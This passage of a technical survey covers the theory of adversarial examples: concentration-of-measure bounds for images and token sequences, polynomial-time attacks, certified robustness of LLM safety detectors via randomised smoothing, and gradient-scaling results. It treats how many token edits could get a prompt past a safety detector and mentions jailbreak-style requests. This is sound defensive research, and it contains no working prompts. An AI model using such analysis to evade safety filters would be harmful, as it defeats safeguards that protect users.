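brings it to half the cube, and a further expansion by ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²). For V₀ = 1/1,000, ε₀ is about 1.48.

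This extra distance does not depend on n. If the typical change per value is fixed, ε grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible compared with ε as n increases. At a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ per value, an image with 150,528 values allows ε = 3.9, and aiming at a particular label adds 38% to that distance. For an image with 100 times as many values, it would add less than 4%.

The relative increase in length vanishes only if ε grows in this way. When U is 2, the untargeted theorem already shows that nearly all points are unsafe at ε = 1 for every n, so adding 1.48 more than doubles the length, however large the image. The assumption about V₀ is also open to doubt. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that if the number of labels is fixed, their average share of the cube is fixed too. But a network could give a single label to almost all the noise-like images that make up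 most of the cube.

The theorems compare as follows:

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density of the class is at most U | The class's label fills at most half the space | Label differs from the original's true class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with k normal inputs | No label covers over half the probability | Label changes |
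| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Whole distribution is concentrated | Error region is not negligible | Label is wrong for the changed input |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Density of the class is at most U | Every label fills at least a share V₀ | Changed input gets the chosen label |

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localised. People recognise photographs robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localised.

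The proof scales images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Let A be the part of the ball that the classifier gives a certain label, and let A⁻ be the points of A that are at least ε from its edge. Only the points in A⁻ are safe. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum volume for a set after thickening, and A contains A⁻ thickened by ε, so

vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε · vol(ball)^(1/n).

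Since A lies inside the ball, vol(ball) is at least vol(A). Putting vol(A) in its place and rearranging gives

vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · vol(A).

In three dimensions with ε = 0.1, the safe part can be up to 73% of the region. In 3,072 dimensions with the same ε, it is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the region, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies just under its surface. A classifier is robust only if nearly all of a class lies in the safe part.

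This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. The proof assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 from the edge of the ball, and a ball of radius 0.9 has only 0.9ⁿ of the full volume, so data spread evenly through that smaller ball count as localised. But if two classes split the smaller ball in half, nearly every point is close to the boundary between them, and no classifier can be robust.

Localisation is therefore not sufficient, and Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Each class must have a set that holds nearly all its members, and few of those members may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier then gives each class's label to everything within ε of its set, except points also within ε of another set. If an image starts in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others, a change of length ε leaves it within ε of its own set and more than ε from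 the rest. This construction relies on the gap between the classes and makes no use of volume. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but gives no general way to learn one from examples.

Their example on the sphere shows how such data escape the earlier theorems. The first class lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The size of the ring of points at angle θ from P is proportional to sin^(n−2) θ, which is tiny for small θ. The density of the first class is proportional to 1/sin^(n−2) θ, which cancels this factor and makes every angle from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. This density is infinite at P, so V is infinite and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee.

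Pal and colleagues analyse a classifier whose boundary is at 0.1 radians, the edge of the first class. A change of 0.01 defeats it on a tenth of the first class, and a change of 0.1 defeats it on the whole class. A boundary further out does much better. Concentration of measure helps the defender here, because it puts nearly all of the second class close to the equator, about 1.57 radians from P, and leaves a wide, almost empty gap between the classes. With n = 100 and the boundary at 0.8 radians, even a change of 0.5 succeeds on only about 0.2% of all points.

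In more realistic data, each class might lie near its own low-dimensional flat surface. Pal and colleagues built an MNIST classifier on this assumption. It was about 97% accurate, and its guarantees cover some image changes that randomised smoothing cannot certify.

### Directions that lead off the data surface

If images lie on a k-dimensional surface in n-dimensional input space, the number of independent directions leading off the surface, n − k, is called the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the attacker start from any point on the surface and move by up to ε, so a robust classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. This tube has n dimensions even if the surface has only two.

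A robust classifier can exist even when the codimension is high. The decision boundary can be the set of points that are equally close to two classes and no closer to a third. If ε is less than the shortest distance from the data to this boundary, the classifier correctly labels every point within ε of the data. Adding dimensions that the data do not use leaves that distance unchanged.

The harder part is learning such a boundary. Adversarial training teaches a network to be right in balls of radius ε around its training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that N of these balls cover at most a share of the tube of the order of

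(2π/(n − k))^(k/2) · N · ε^k / (area of the surface),

where "area" means k-dimensional volume. This share falls towards zero as the codimension rises. One of their artificial datasets consists of two parallel 20×20 squares, two units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around those points cover both squares completely. With n = 100, the same balls fill no more than about 3.5% of the tube. A network could still be right in the rest of the tube, but its training does not require it.

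In experiments, networks adversarially trained on the squares with a budget of 1 still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and the distance at which these appeared shrank as the codimension rose. Nearly quadrupling the number of training points, and then doing so again, helped but did not solve the problem. Ordinary networks also became less robust as the codimension grew on another dataset, two circles inside a space of up to 501 dimensions. At codimensions of 10, 100 and 500, over 90% of the attacks pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface.

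A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, did not have this problem on the same data. A step in a direction that none of the data use adds the same amount to the squared distance to every training point, so the closest one stays the closest. For the two squares, the theory guarantees that no change shorter than 0.75 can fool it. The evidence on the circles is weaker because those attacks targeted the networks, not the nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest neighbours succeeded. Still, the result for the squares shows that codimension causes adversarial examples only when combined with a learning method that leaves the extra directions unconstrained.

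### Density against dimension

In the cube theorem, n and U pull in opposite directions. If the typical change per value is fixed, ε grows with √n and the safe volume shrinks exponentially. With a fixed U, adversarial examples become unavoidable as images grow. But U can grow exponentially too. If U = exp(λn), then for large n the guarantee begins only when the typical change per value reaches

√(λ/π),

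and adding more dimensions does not lower this threshold.

A slight restriction on the data is enough to produce such growth. If a class is spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.99 instead of 1, λ is about 0.01, and U is about 10⁶⁵⁷ for an image with 150,528 values. The guarantee then begins at about 14 levels per value, compared with less than one when U = 2. With sides of 0.9, it begins at about 47 levels.

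Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels also raises U, which cancels the rise in n. Shafahi and colleagues prove that when each pixel is replaced with a b×b block, the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The number of values grows by a factor of b², so the change per value stays the same.

However, data with a large U can still be unsafe. If two classes each take half of the smaller cube with sides of 0.99, rescaling that cube to full size gives U = 2 again, and a change of length 0.99 makes over 98% of the points unsafe. U compares a class with the whole space of possible images, while an attack's success depends on the distance to the next class. The cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when U stays small enough as n grows, and a high input dimension alone does not ensure that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that classes of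 photographs are strongly localised, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them at changes too small to see. It leaves open whether the gaps between those classes are wide enough for a robust classifier.

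## What the theorems say about sequences of tokens

The argument behind the earlier theorems also applies to text, even though an attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of slightly changing pixel values. This is because measure also concentrates when distance is the number of tokens changed. The bound is strong for long sequences and weak for short prompts, and it assumes that tokens are independent of one another, which is not true of real text.

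### Counting changed tokens

Let x be a sequence of n tokens, each drawn independently. Let S be any set of sequences with total probability μ, such as a classifier's error region, and let f(x) be the smallest number of tokens an attacker must replace to turn x into a member of S. Replacing one token of x changes f(x) by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that f(x) is at least t below its mean m is at most exp(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for the probability that f(x) is at least t above m.

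Both halves of the inequality are useful here:

1. Members of S have f = 0, which is m below the average. This happens with probability μ, so μ ≤ exp(−2m²/n), and therefore m ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ)/2).
2. At most a fraction δ of sequences have an f that exceeds m by √(n · ln(1/δ)/2) or more.

Together, these steps show that an attacker can reach S from all but a fraction δ of sequences by changing at most

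√(n · ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n · ln(1/δ)/2)

tokens. With δ = 1%, the formula gives:

| Tokens in the sequence | Changes if μ = 1/2 | Changes if μ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 (47%) | 18.5 (93%) |
| 100 | 21 (21%) | 41 (41%) |
| 1,000 | 67 (6.7%) | 131 (13%) |
| 100,000 | 666 (0.7%) | 1,311 (1.3%) |

The formula does not depend on vocabulary size. It is the same whether a coordinate has two possible values, 50,000 or a continuous range, so discreteness alone offers no protection. Sequence length matters much more. An attacker who may change 10 tokens of a 20-token prompt is more or less writing a new prompt. For an error region of one in a million, the formula gives no information about sequences of 17 tokens or fewer, because it allows every token to change.

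For some filters, the number of replacements needed really does grow as the square root of n. One example is a filter that flags a text if at least half of its tokens are on a list, where a random token is on the list half the time. In a text of 1,000 random tokens, the number on the list typically differs from 500 by about 16, and 99% of the unflagged texts are within about 41 replacements of being flagged. No attack can reach 99% of these texts with fewer replacements, and the general bound of 67 is less than twice as high.

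Some words matter more than others, and the argument can allow for this by giving each token a weight, which is how much of the budget changing it uses. The n in the formula then becomes the sum of the squared weights. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens have weight 5 and the rest have weight 1, the budget for μ = 1/2 rises from 67 to 99.

### Bits and sparse image changes

Diochnos and colleagues analysed random bit strings in detail, using the error-region definition. The sets of bit strings that expand most slowly are known to be Hamming balls, each of which contains every string within a certain number of flips of some centre. This fact gives tighter bounds than McDiarmid's inequality. If a classifier gets 1% of n-bit strings wrong, an attacker can raise that to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n bits per string. For 1,000-bit strings, that is 74 bits, compared with 96 from McDiarmid's inequality. The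 average distance from a string to the nearest error is at most about 1.17√n, or 37 bits out of 1,000.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for images when the attacker may change only a few values but can set each of them to anything between 0 and 1. For a class whose label fills at most half the cube, the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within k changed values is at least

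1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n),

where U is the class's peak density, as in the cube theorem. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, so that U = 2, then 99% of images are unsafe once k reaches 2.45√n. That is 69 of the 784 values in an MNIST image, and 950 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, or 0.6%.

When changes are counted this way, the same mathematics applies to images and token sequences. Images are easier to attack because they have far more coordinates and because an attacker can also change all of them by an amount too small to see. In a text of 1,000 tokens, however, a reader would surely notice 67 replaced tokens, or one in every 15.

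### From random sequences to language

Tokens in real text are far from independent. If half of all documents were in English and half in French, the formula would imply that nearly every English document of 1,000 tokens is within 67 changes of a French one, but the attacker would actually have to replace almost every word. Weak dependence between neighbouring tokens would weaken the theorem only slightly, but language, topic and style make tokens dependent across a whole document.

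The approach of Shafahi and colleagues does not require the data themselves to have independent coordinates. It compares a class with all possible inputs, through U. For text, this comparison fails because almost every sequence of tokens is gibberish. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and sensible text leaves m plausible choices at each position. Sensible sequences then make up only (m/V)ⁿ of the total. If a class is spread evenly over them, U is (V/m)ⁿ, and the sharper inequality in the appendix of Shafahi and colleagues gives a guarantee for long sequences only when the attacker may change a share of the tokens greater than

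√(ln(V/m)/2).

With V = 50,000 and m = 100, this comes to 1.76, so the attacker would have to change more tokens than the text contains. The share is below 1 only when m exceeds about 6,800, and ordinary text rarely leaves that many plausible choices. The theorem therefore does not guarantee adversarial examples for sensible text, although they may still exist for other reasons.

Another difficulty is that a small edit can change a sentence's meaning. If an attacker adds "not" to "these mushrooms are safe to eat" and the classifier rightly changes its verdict, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a successful attack. Those two definitions work only if the attacker's edits preserve whatever determines the correct answer.

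Some token edits leave the text itself unchanged. A tokeniser usually splits a text in one standard way, but other splits spell out exactly the same characters. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) studies an attacker who picks among these splits, with a budget counted in token edits. It derives a robustness bound that depends on which splits are within the budget and which ones the model can encounter in training. Because the text stays the same, all three definitions agree wherever the model's original answer was right.

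The error-region definition doesn't require that restriction, and it also works when there is no original input. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon doesn't need to stay close to any particular prompt. Distance is then irrelevant, and an adversarial example exists if the error region contains even one prompt the attacker could send, so the argument doesn't require concentration of measure.

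Researchers who work with distance limits acknowledge this gap. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that a limit on distance covers only some possible attackers. Maloyan (2026) proves in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks that stay close to an original input have a success rate of at most 1 − R, where R is the expected probability that a small change leaves the system's decision the same. For attacks that do not stay close, the thesis offers an empirical model instead of a theorem.

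### Finding the change

Even when a theorem guarantees that a successful change exists, an attacker has to find it. If the attacker can choose the tokens at k given positions from a vocabulary of V, there are Vᵏ candidates. For V = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion for two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ for 20. If the attacker can also choose which 67 tokens to replace in a text of 1,000, there are about 10⁴²⁰ candidates.

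These counts alone don't measure how hard it is to find an adversarial example. If one candidate in a thousand works, about a thousand random guesses will probably find one. A CIFAR-10 image whose values may each change by up to eight levels has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions, yet an attacker with the model's weights can often find a damaging one in a single step. The attacker can use one gradient to compare every direction, and the effects of small changes add up. Replacing a token is a discrete jump whose effect depends on the other tokens, so the two best single replacements may work badly together.

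*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gave a polynomial-time attack that finds adversarial examples in discrete data. It works when the coordinates are independent and the classifier has a constant error rate, meaning one that does not shrink as the number of coordinates, n, grows. The attack changes on the order of √n coordinates. Because its running time grows only as a power of n, defenders cannot rely on the search being too slow under these conditions.

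The attack goes through the sequence from left to right. At each position, it estimates the chance that the sequence would end up in the error region if all the remaining tokens were random. It replaces the token if the best alternative would raise this chance by at least a set amount, roughly 1/√n, or if keeping the token would lower it by that much. Each replacement adds at least 1/√n to a chance that cannot exceed 1, so the attack makes at most on the order of √n replacements. The tokens it keeps raise or lower the chance by smaller amounts that mostly cancel.

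This method fails for accurate classifiers. If the error rate is below about 1/√n, which is 3% for 1,000 tokens, the small changes can reduce the chance to zero without triggering a replacement. *Computational Concentration of Measure* solves this by using ratios. The improved attack replaces a token when doing so would multiply the chance by a set factor, or when keeping it would divide the chance by that factor. It therefore responds to the same proportional change whether the chance is one in a million or one in two.

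With exact knowledge of the chances, the improved attack always reaches the error region and makes at most

√(2n · ln(1/μ))

replacements on average. For 1,000 tokens and an error rate of 1%, that is 96. McDiarmid's inequality puts the average distance to the nearest error at no more than 48, so the attack's limit is exactly twice the existence limit, whatever the values of n and μ. In practice, the attacker has to estimate the chances from random samples. The running time is polynomial in n and in 1/μ, and an error rate of one in a million makes the estimates very expensive.

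For both attacks, the attacker must also be able to draw random samples from the data distribution and test whether any given sequence is an error, which requires knowing both the correct answer and the classifier's. Neither attack needs the model's weights.

But attackers have to send queries that look nothing like the original input. *Computational Concentration of Measure* proves that if an attacker learns only whether each query is an error, and every query stays within the distance allowed for the final answer, then no polynomial number of queries is enough in general. Within that distance, every reply is "no" until the attack succeeds, so the replies don't help the attacker choose the next query. The same limit applies to an attacker who picks all the queries in advance.

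A majority vote among 10,000 random bits, each worth +1 or −1, shows why blind guessing fails. The total is typically about 100 away from zero. Flipping 50 well-chosen bits shifts it by 100, but flipping 100 bits at random typically shifts it by only 20. The successful attacks identify which bits matter by testing random completions of the sequence, most of which are far from the original. An attacker who can see a score or a gradient can identify them more directly, and the lower bound does not cover that case.

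*Computational Concentration of Measure* also extends the attack to sequences whose tokens depend on one another. The attacker watches a random process produce the sequence and may override some of its choices, after which the process continues from the altered text. About √n overrides are again enough, up to factors that depend on the error rate, but a single override can change nearly every token that follows. For example, if the process is a language model that writes English or French with equal probability, overriding the first word might switch the whole document to French. The result therefore applies to interference with text as a model generates it, and does not show that a finished document has an adversarial example a few edits away.

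Outside these settings, the question is more open. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that the original polynomial-time result applies only to independent coordinates and Hamming distance, and does not cover natural data such as images and voice. It proposes calling a classifier computationally robust if no attacker from a given class can succeed much more often than a base rate. A classifier could meet this standard even if adversarial examples exist near every input.

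### Guarantees against a few changes

To rule out every successful change, a defender needs a proof that covers all sequences within the budget. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a full proof intractable for token sequences and offers a rougher analysis of the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Swapping one token for another has the same effect as changing the weights in that table, so a swap is harmless if the equivalent weight change is small enough for the model to tolerate. Only a small fraction of swaps pass this test.

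Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for text as well as for images. Suppose a safety detector classifies each prompt many times, with each token hidden independently with probability 0.9, and the majority result is used. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are hidden with probability 0.9ᵈ, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have from the original prompt. A detector that always flagged the original must therefore flag the altered prompt at least 53% of the time after six replacements. After seven, the guarantee falls to 48%, which no longer ensures a majority. The method requires the detector to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens.

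In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate such guarantees for several ways of altering the text. They start from how often the detector flags altered copies of the original prompt, then assume the least favourable detector consistent with that figure. This detector flags the copies that are likely to come from the original prompt but unlikely to come from the attacked one. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the items with the greatest total value that fit in a limited space.

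When tokens were randomly replaced instead of hidden, a detector built on GPT-4o was guaranteed to withstand an average of 2.02 changed tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. When the attacker could substitute tokens only in a region added to the request, a detector built on Llama-3-8B was guaranteed to withstand an average of 6.41. These figures are lower limits, so an attacker may need to change more tokens to succeed.

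Better methods may raise these numbers, but only up to a limit, because added tokens can change what a prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector that still flagged the prompt after every possible addition of that length would sometimes be wrong.

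## Theorems about neural networks and the size of their input gradients

The theorems discussed so far derive adversarial examples from the way data spread through a space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this explains errors on photographs, because neighbouring pixels match more closely in a larger photograph. The data therefore become more tightly packed as n grows, and the extra detail should make classification easier. They instead attribute the errors to the classifier, arguing that ordinary neural networks respond too strongly when many input values change slightly at once.

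### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The gradient of this total is simply the list of weights, so if their average size is a, the fast gradient sign method raises the total by

ε · a · n.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect, which can grow in proportion to n while the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to fail in the same way because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

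In *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, Dube (2018) objects that the total also grows with n. The input and the weight vector both become longer, so most inputs lie further from the decision boundary and the attacker needs a larger ε.

Whether this objection holds depends on the weights. If each pixel is copied into a 2×2 block, with its weight copied to all four pixels and the threshold multiplied by four, the attack's effect is four times as large, but so is the gap it has to close, so the classifier is as robust as before. If instead the input's contributions to the total have mixed signs, they largely cancel and the total grows only as √n, while the attacker's contributions all have the same sign and their sum grows as n.

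### Why the effect grows as √n

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out which case applies to standard networks. By their rule, a small ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the gradient's *dual norm* for an ℓ∞ budget. The same rule holds for other ℓp budgets, with the dual norm being the ℓq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the gradient's Euclidean length.

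Suppose the gradient's entries have a typical size g, so that its ℓq norm is about g · n^(1/q). If the change per value is fixed at ε∞, the ℓp budget is ε∞ · n^(1/p). The rise in the loss is then about

ε∞ · n^(1/p) · g · n^(1/q) = ε∞ · n · g

for every choice of p. It stays bounded as images grow only if g shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

In a standard network before training, g shrinks only as 1/√n. The initial weights are random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs each neuron receives, which keeps signals about equally strong from layer to layer. A neuron with n inputs therefore has weights of about 1/√n, and the attack's effect grows as ε∞ · √n.

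A single neuron connected to every input value shows the difference this makes. Let its weights be normally distributed with variance 1/n, and scale the input so that a typical value has size 1. The output then has a standard deviation of 1 for every n. Moving each value up or down by ε at random shifts the output by about ε, again for every n. The attacker shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 0.8 · ε · √n. Here are the results for ε = 0.01, which is about half a brightness level in an ordinary photograph:

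| Image | n | Shift from random changes | Shift from the attack | Outputs whose sign the attack can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32×32) | 3,072 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 34% |
| ImageNet (224×224) | 150,528 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

The larger image has 49 times as many values, so the attack's effect is seven times as large. Starting with weights of order 1/n would not help this neuron, because its output and the attack's effect would shrink by the same factor. In a deep network, the signal would also fade before it reached the last layer, making training impossible.

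Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A neuron with k inputs has weights of variance 2/k and is active half the time, so each step along a path multiplies the expected square of its contribution by 1/k. Adding up all the paths cancels all these factors except the 1/n from the input, so the network's depth and width don't affect the growth.

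The theorem covers fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. It assumes that the weights are random and independent of each other, and that whether a unit is active is independent of the weights. It does not cover residual networks, where signals can skip layers.

Layers that average neighbouring values are an exception. An average of k values gives each a weight of 1/k instead of about 1/√k, which makes the gradient smaller. The theory predicts that if averaging alone reduces the image to a single position, the attack's effect at the start of training does not depend on n. On CIFAR-10, trained networks with averaging layers were more robust than similar networks without them and about equally accurate, but the gain in robustness was smaller than predicted.

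### Image size after training

Training changes the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Copying pixels does not in itself make robust classification harder, so any extra vulnerability must come from the networks.

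After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries on test images still grew in proportion to √n. Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most a fifth of a brightness level succeeded more often on larger images, even though accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it. When the maximum perturbation ε is small, training on equal parts original and attacked images has nearly the same effect as adding ε/2 times the gradient's dual norm to the loss, so it directly penalises large gradients. With strong enough training, the networks reached the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every image size, as if they had first shrunk each image back to 32 pixels a side. Accuracy began to fall at roughly the training strength that almost eliminated the dependence.

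In real photographs, extra pixels add detail. In a second test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues sorted about 80,000 ImageNet photographs into 12 broad classes and compared versions at 256 pixels a side with smaller ones. Vulnerability depended on image size much as it had in the first test. With adversarial training, however, the networks had much better combinations of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on the reduced images. Shrinking photographs before classifying them would therefore discard detail that a robust network can use.

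In the experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the gradients at training images also shrank during training and stopped depending on n, while those at test images grew and scaled with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their large initial gradients away from the training images.

Confidence may explain part of the difference. The gradient of the loss shrinks as a network assigns more probability to the correct label, and networks tend to be most confident about images they were trained on. So a small gradient at a training image is weak evidence that the network's answer is hard to change.

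### Random networks

A large gradient does not by itself prove that an adversarial example is nearby, because the gradient could shrink or change direction within a short distance. Several papers rule this out for networks with random weights. They consider two-class networks that choose a label by the sign of the output, and count an attack as successful if the sign changes. The usual guarantee is a distance of about

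‖x‖/√n,

where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input. This is 1.8% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224×224 image, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved this, up to a logarithmic factor, for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient stays above a minimum size throughout a region around a typical input, so an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps flips the sign of the output before leaving that region. The proof works for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust.

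They also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling each image to a length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units.

For two-layer networks, one step is enough, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. If inputs have length √n, the proof rests on three facts:

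- The output is typically about 1 in size.
- The gradient's length is also about 1.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n.

The network is therefore almost linear near the input, and a step of constant length along the gradient is enough to flip the sign. This confirms, for random networks, the idea of Goodfellow and colleagues that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. The hidden layer may be much wider than the input, but not exponentially wide, and the ReLU version requires it to be somewhat wider than n. In simulations with one hidden layer, a single step flipped the sign for every input tested when n and the number of hidden units were both above 50.

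*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks of fixed depth whose layer widths are polynomially related. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers two-layer networks with other activation functions, and proves that the change needed, as a fraction of the input's length, shrinks to zero as n grows.

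*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) later addressed convolutional networks by applying concentration of measure to rotations. Rotating the values at every position of the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer. If negating the input also negates the output, half of all rotations give a positive output and half give a negative one, and almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with enough channels (the separate values at each position).

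Daniely's distance depends mainly on the number of channels, c. It is about ‖x‖/√c for the least favourable inputs and at least about ‖x‖/c for every input. A colour photograph has three channels, so even the smaller distance is about a third of ‖x‖. The proof also gives no method for finding the adversarial change.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the guaranteed distance to an adversarial example to about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of channels times the number of positions. It also proved that a single gradient step finds such an example with probability at least 95%. No theorem of this kind could guarantee a much shorter distance, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about that size.

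The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth units instead of ReLUs, and channel counts that do not rise too much from one layer to the next. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A 224×224 photograph has only three channels, but it has 50,176 positions, and the natural logarithm of that number is 10.8. The theorem may therefore not cover networks that take raw photographs as input.

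None of these proofs covers transformers, the networks behind most language models. The proofs analyse layers whose weights do not depend on the input, but a transformer's attention layers combine activations in proportions that change with the input.

### Trained two-layer networks

Results for random weights need not hold after training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. They studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained until the loss approaches zero. The training set has N nearly perpendicular inputs of norm √n, with a substantial fraction in each class.

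A change with a length of order √(n/N), about 1/√N of the input's length, is enough to alter the trained network's answer on any training input. The same change works for all of them, with its sign reversed for one of the classes. The theorem allows N to be proportional to n only if the inputs are very close to perpendicular, and the change is then about 1/√n of the input's length. For random inputs, N can be only about √n, and the fraction is about n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 3,072, that is 13%, ignoring constant factors as well.

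A simple example shows why training favours the fragile network. There are n training inputs, each with one coordinate equal to √n and the rest zero, and half of them have each label. A robust network can assign one hidden unit to each training input, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the network receives an input close to that one. No change to a training input shorter than √n/2 (15.8 for n = 1,000) can then flip the network's answer.

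Halving the weights of those units and removing the thresholds leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, but each training input now lies exactly at the point where all the other units switch on. A change of length 2.83 activates every unit for the opposite class at once, and together they flip the answer, however large n is. Training with the usual losses tends towards small weights and thresholds for a given set of outputs, so it favours the fragile version.

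In experiments with n between 100 and 1,000, Vardi and colleagues found that a single change much shorter than √n flipped the answers on at least 92% of the training inputs. This held even with n^1.5 training inputs, far more than the theorem allows. The network's width made little difference. However, the inputs were random points with random labels, and the theorem covers only the training inputs. Photographs of the same kind of object are also unlikely to be nearly perpendicular.

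### Whether other networks could escape

The gradient theorems apply to particular network designs and training methods, so they do not prove that adversarial examples are inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including a robust one, although ordinary training does not specifically favor robust functions. On MNIST, training on one-step attacks with ε = 0.25 reduced a network's error rate under such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

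Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that minor design changes will be enough. Even after adversarial training, the gradients in their experiments were much larger at test images than at training images. Stronger training quickly reduced accuracy while many successful attacks were still invisible to people. They suggest building more knowledge about images into the network, so it has less freedom to develop large gradients.

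## Theorems and evidence on trading accuracy for robustness

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 92.2% accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered that figure to 79.6% but raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to 41.9%. Training on an equal mixture of original and attacked images gave 84.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 37.6% on attacked ones. The loss isn't universal, since training on MNIST with a small budget of 0.1 left accuracy on unaltered images at 99.4%. Researchers disagree about whether the larger losses come from the data or from training methods.

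### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset on which no classifier can avoid the loss. Each input has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of n weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose that p = 0.95 and η = 3/√n. With 3,072 weak features, η is 0.054, so the sign of any one of them matches the label 52% of the time. Their average has the same mean, ηy, but a standard deviation of 1/√n, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

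An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.108, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, which is what it would be under the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs with or without the attack.

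Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

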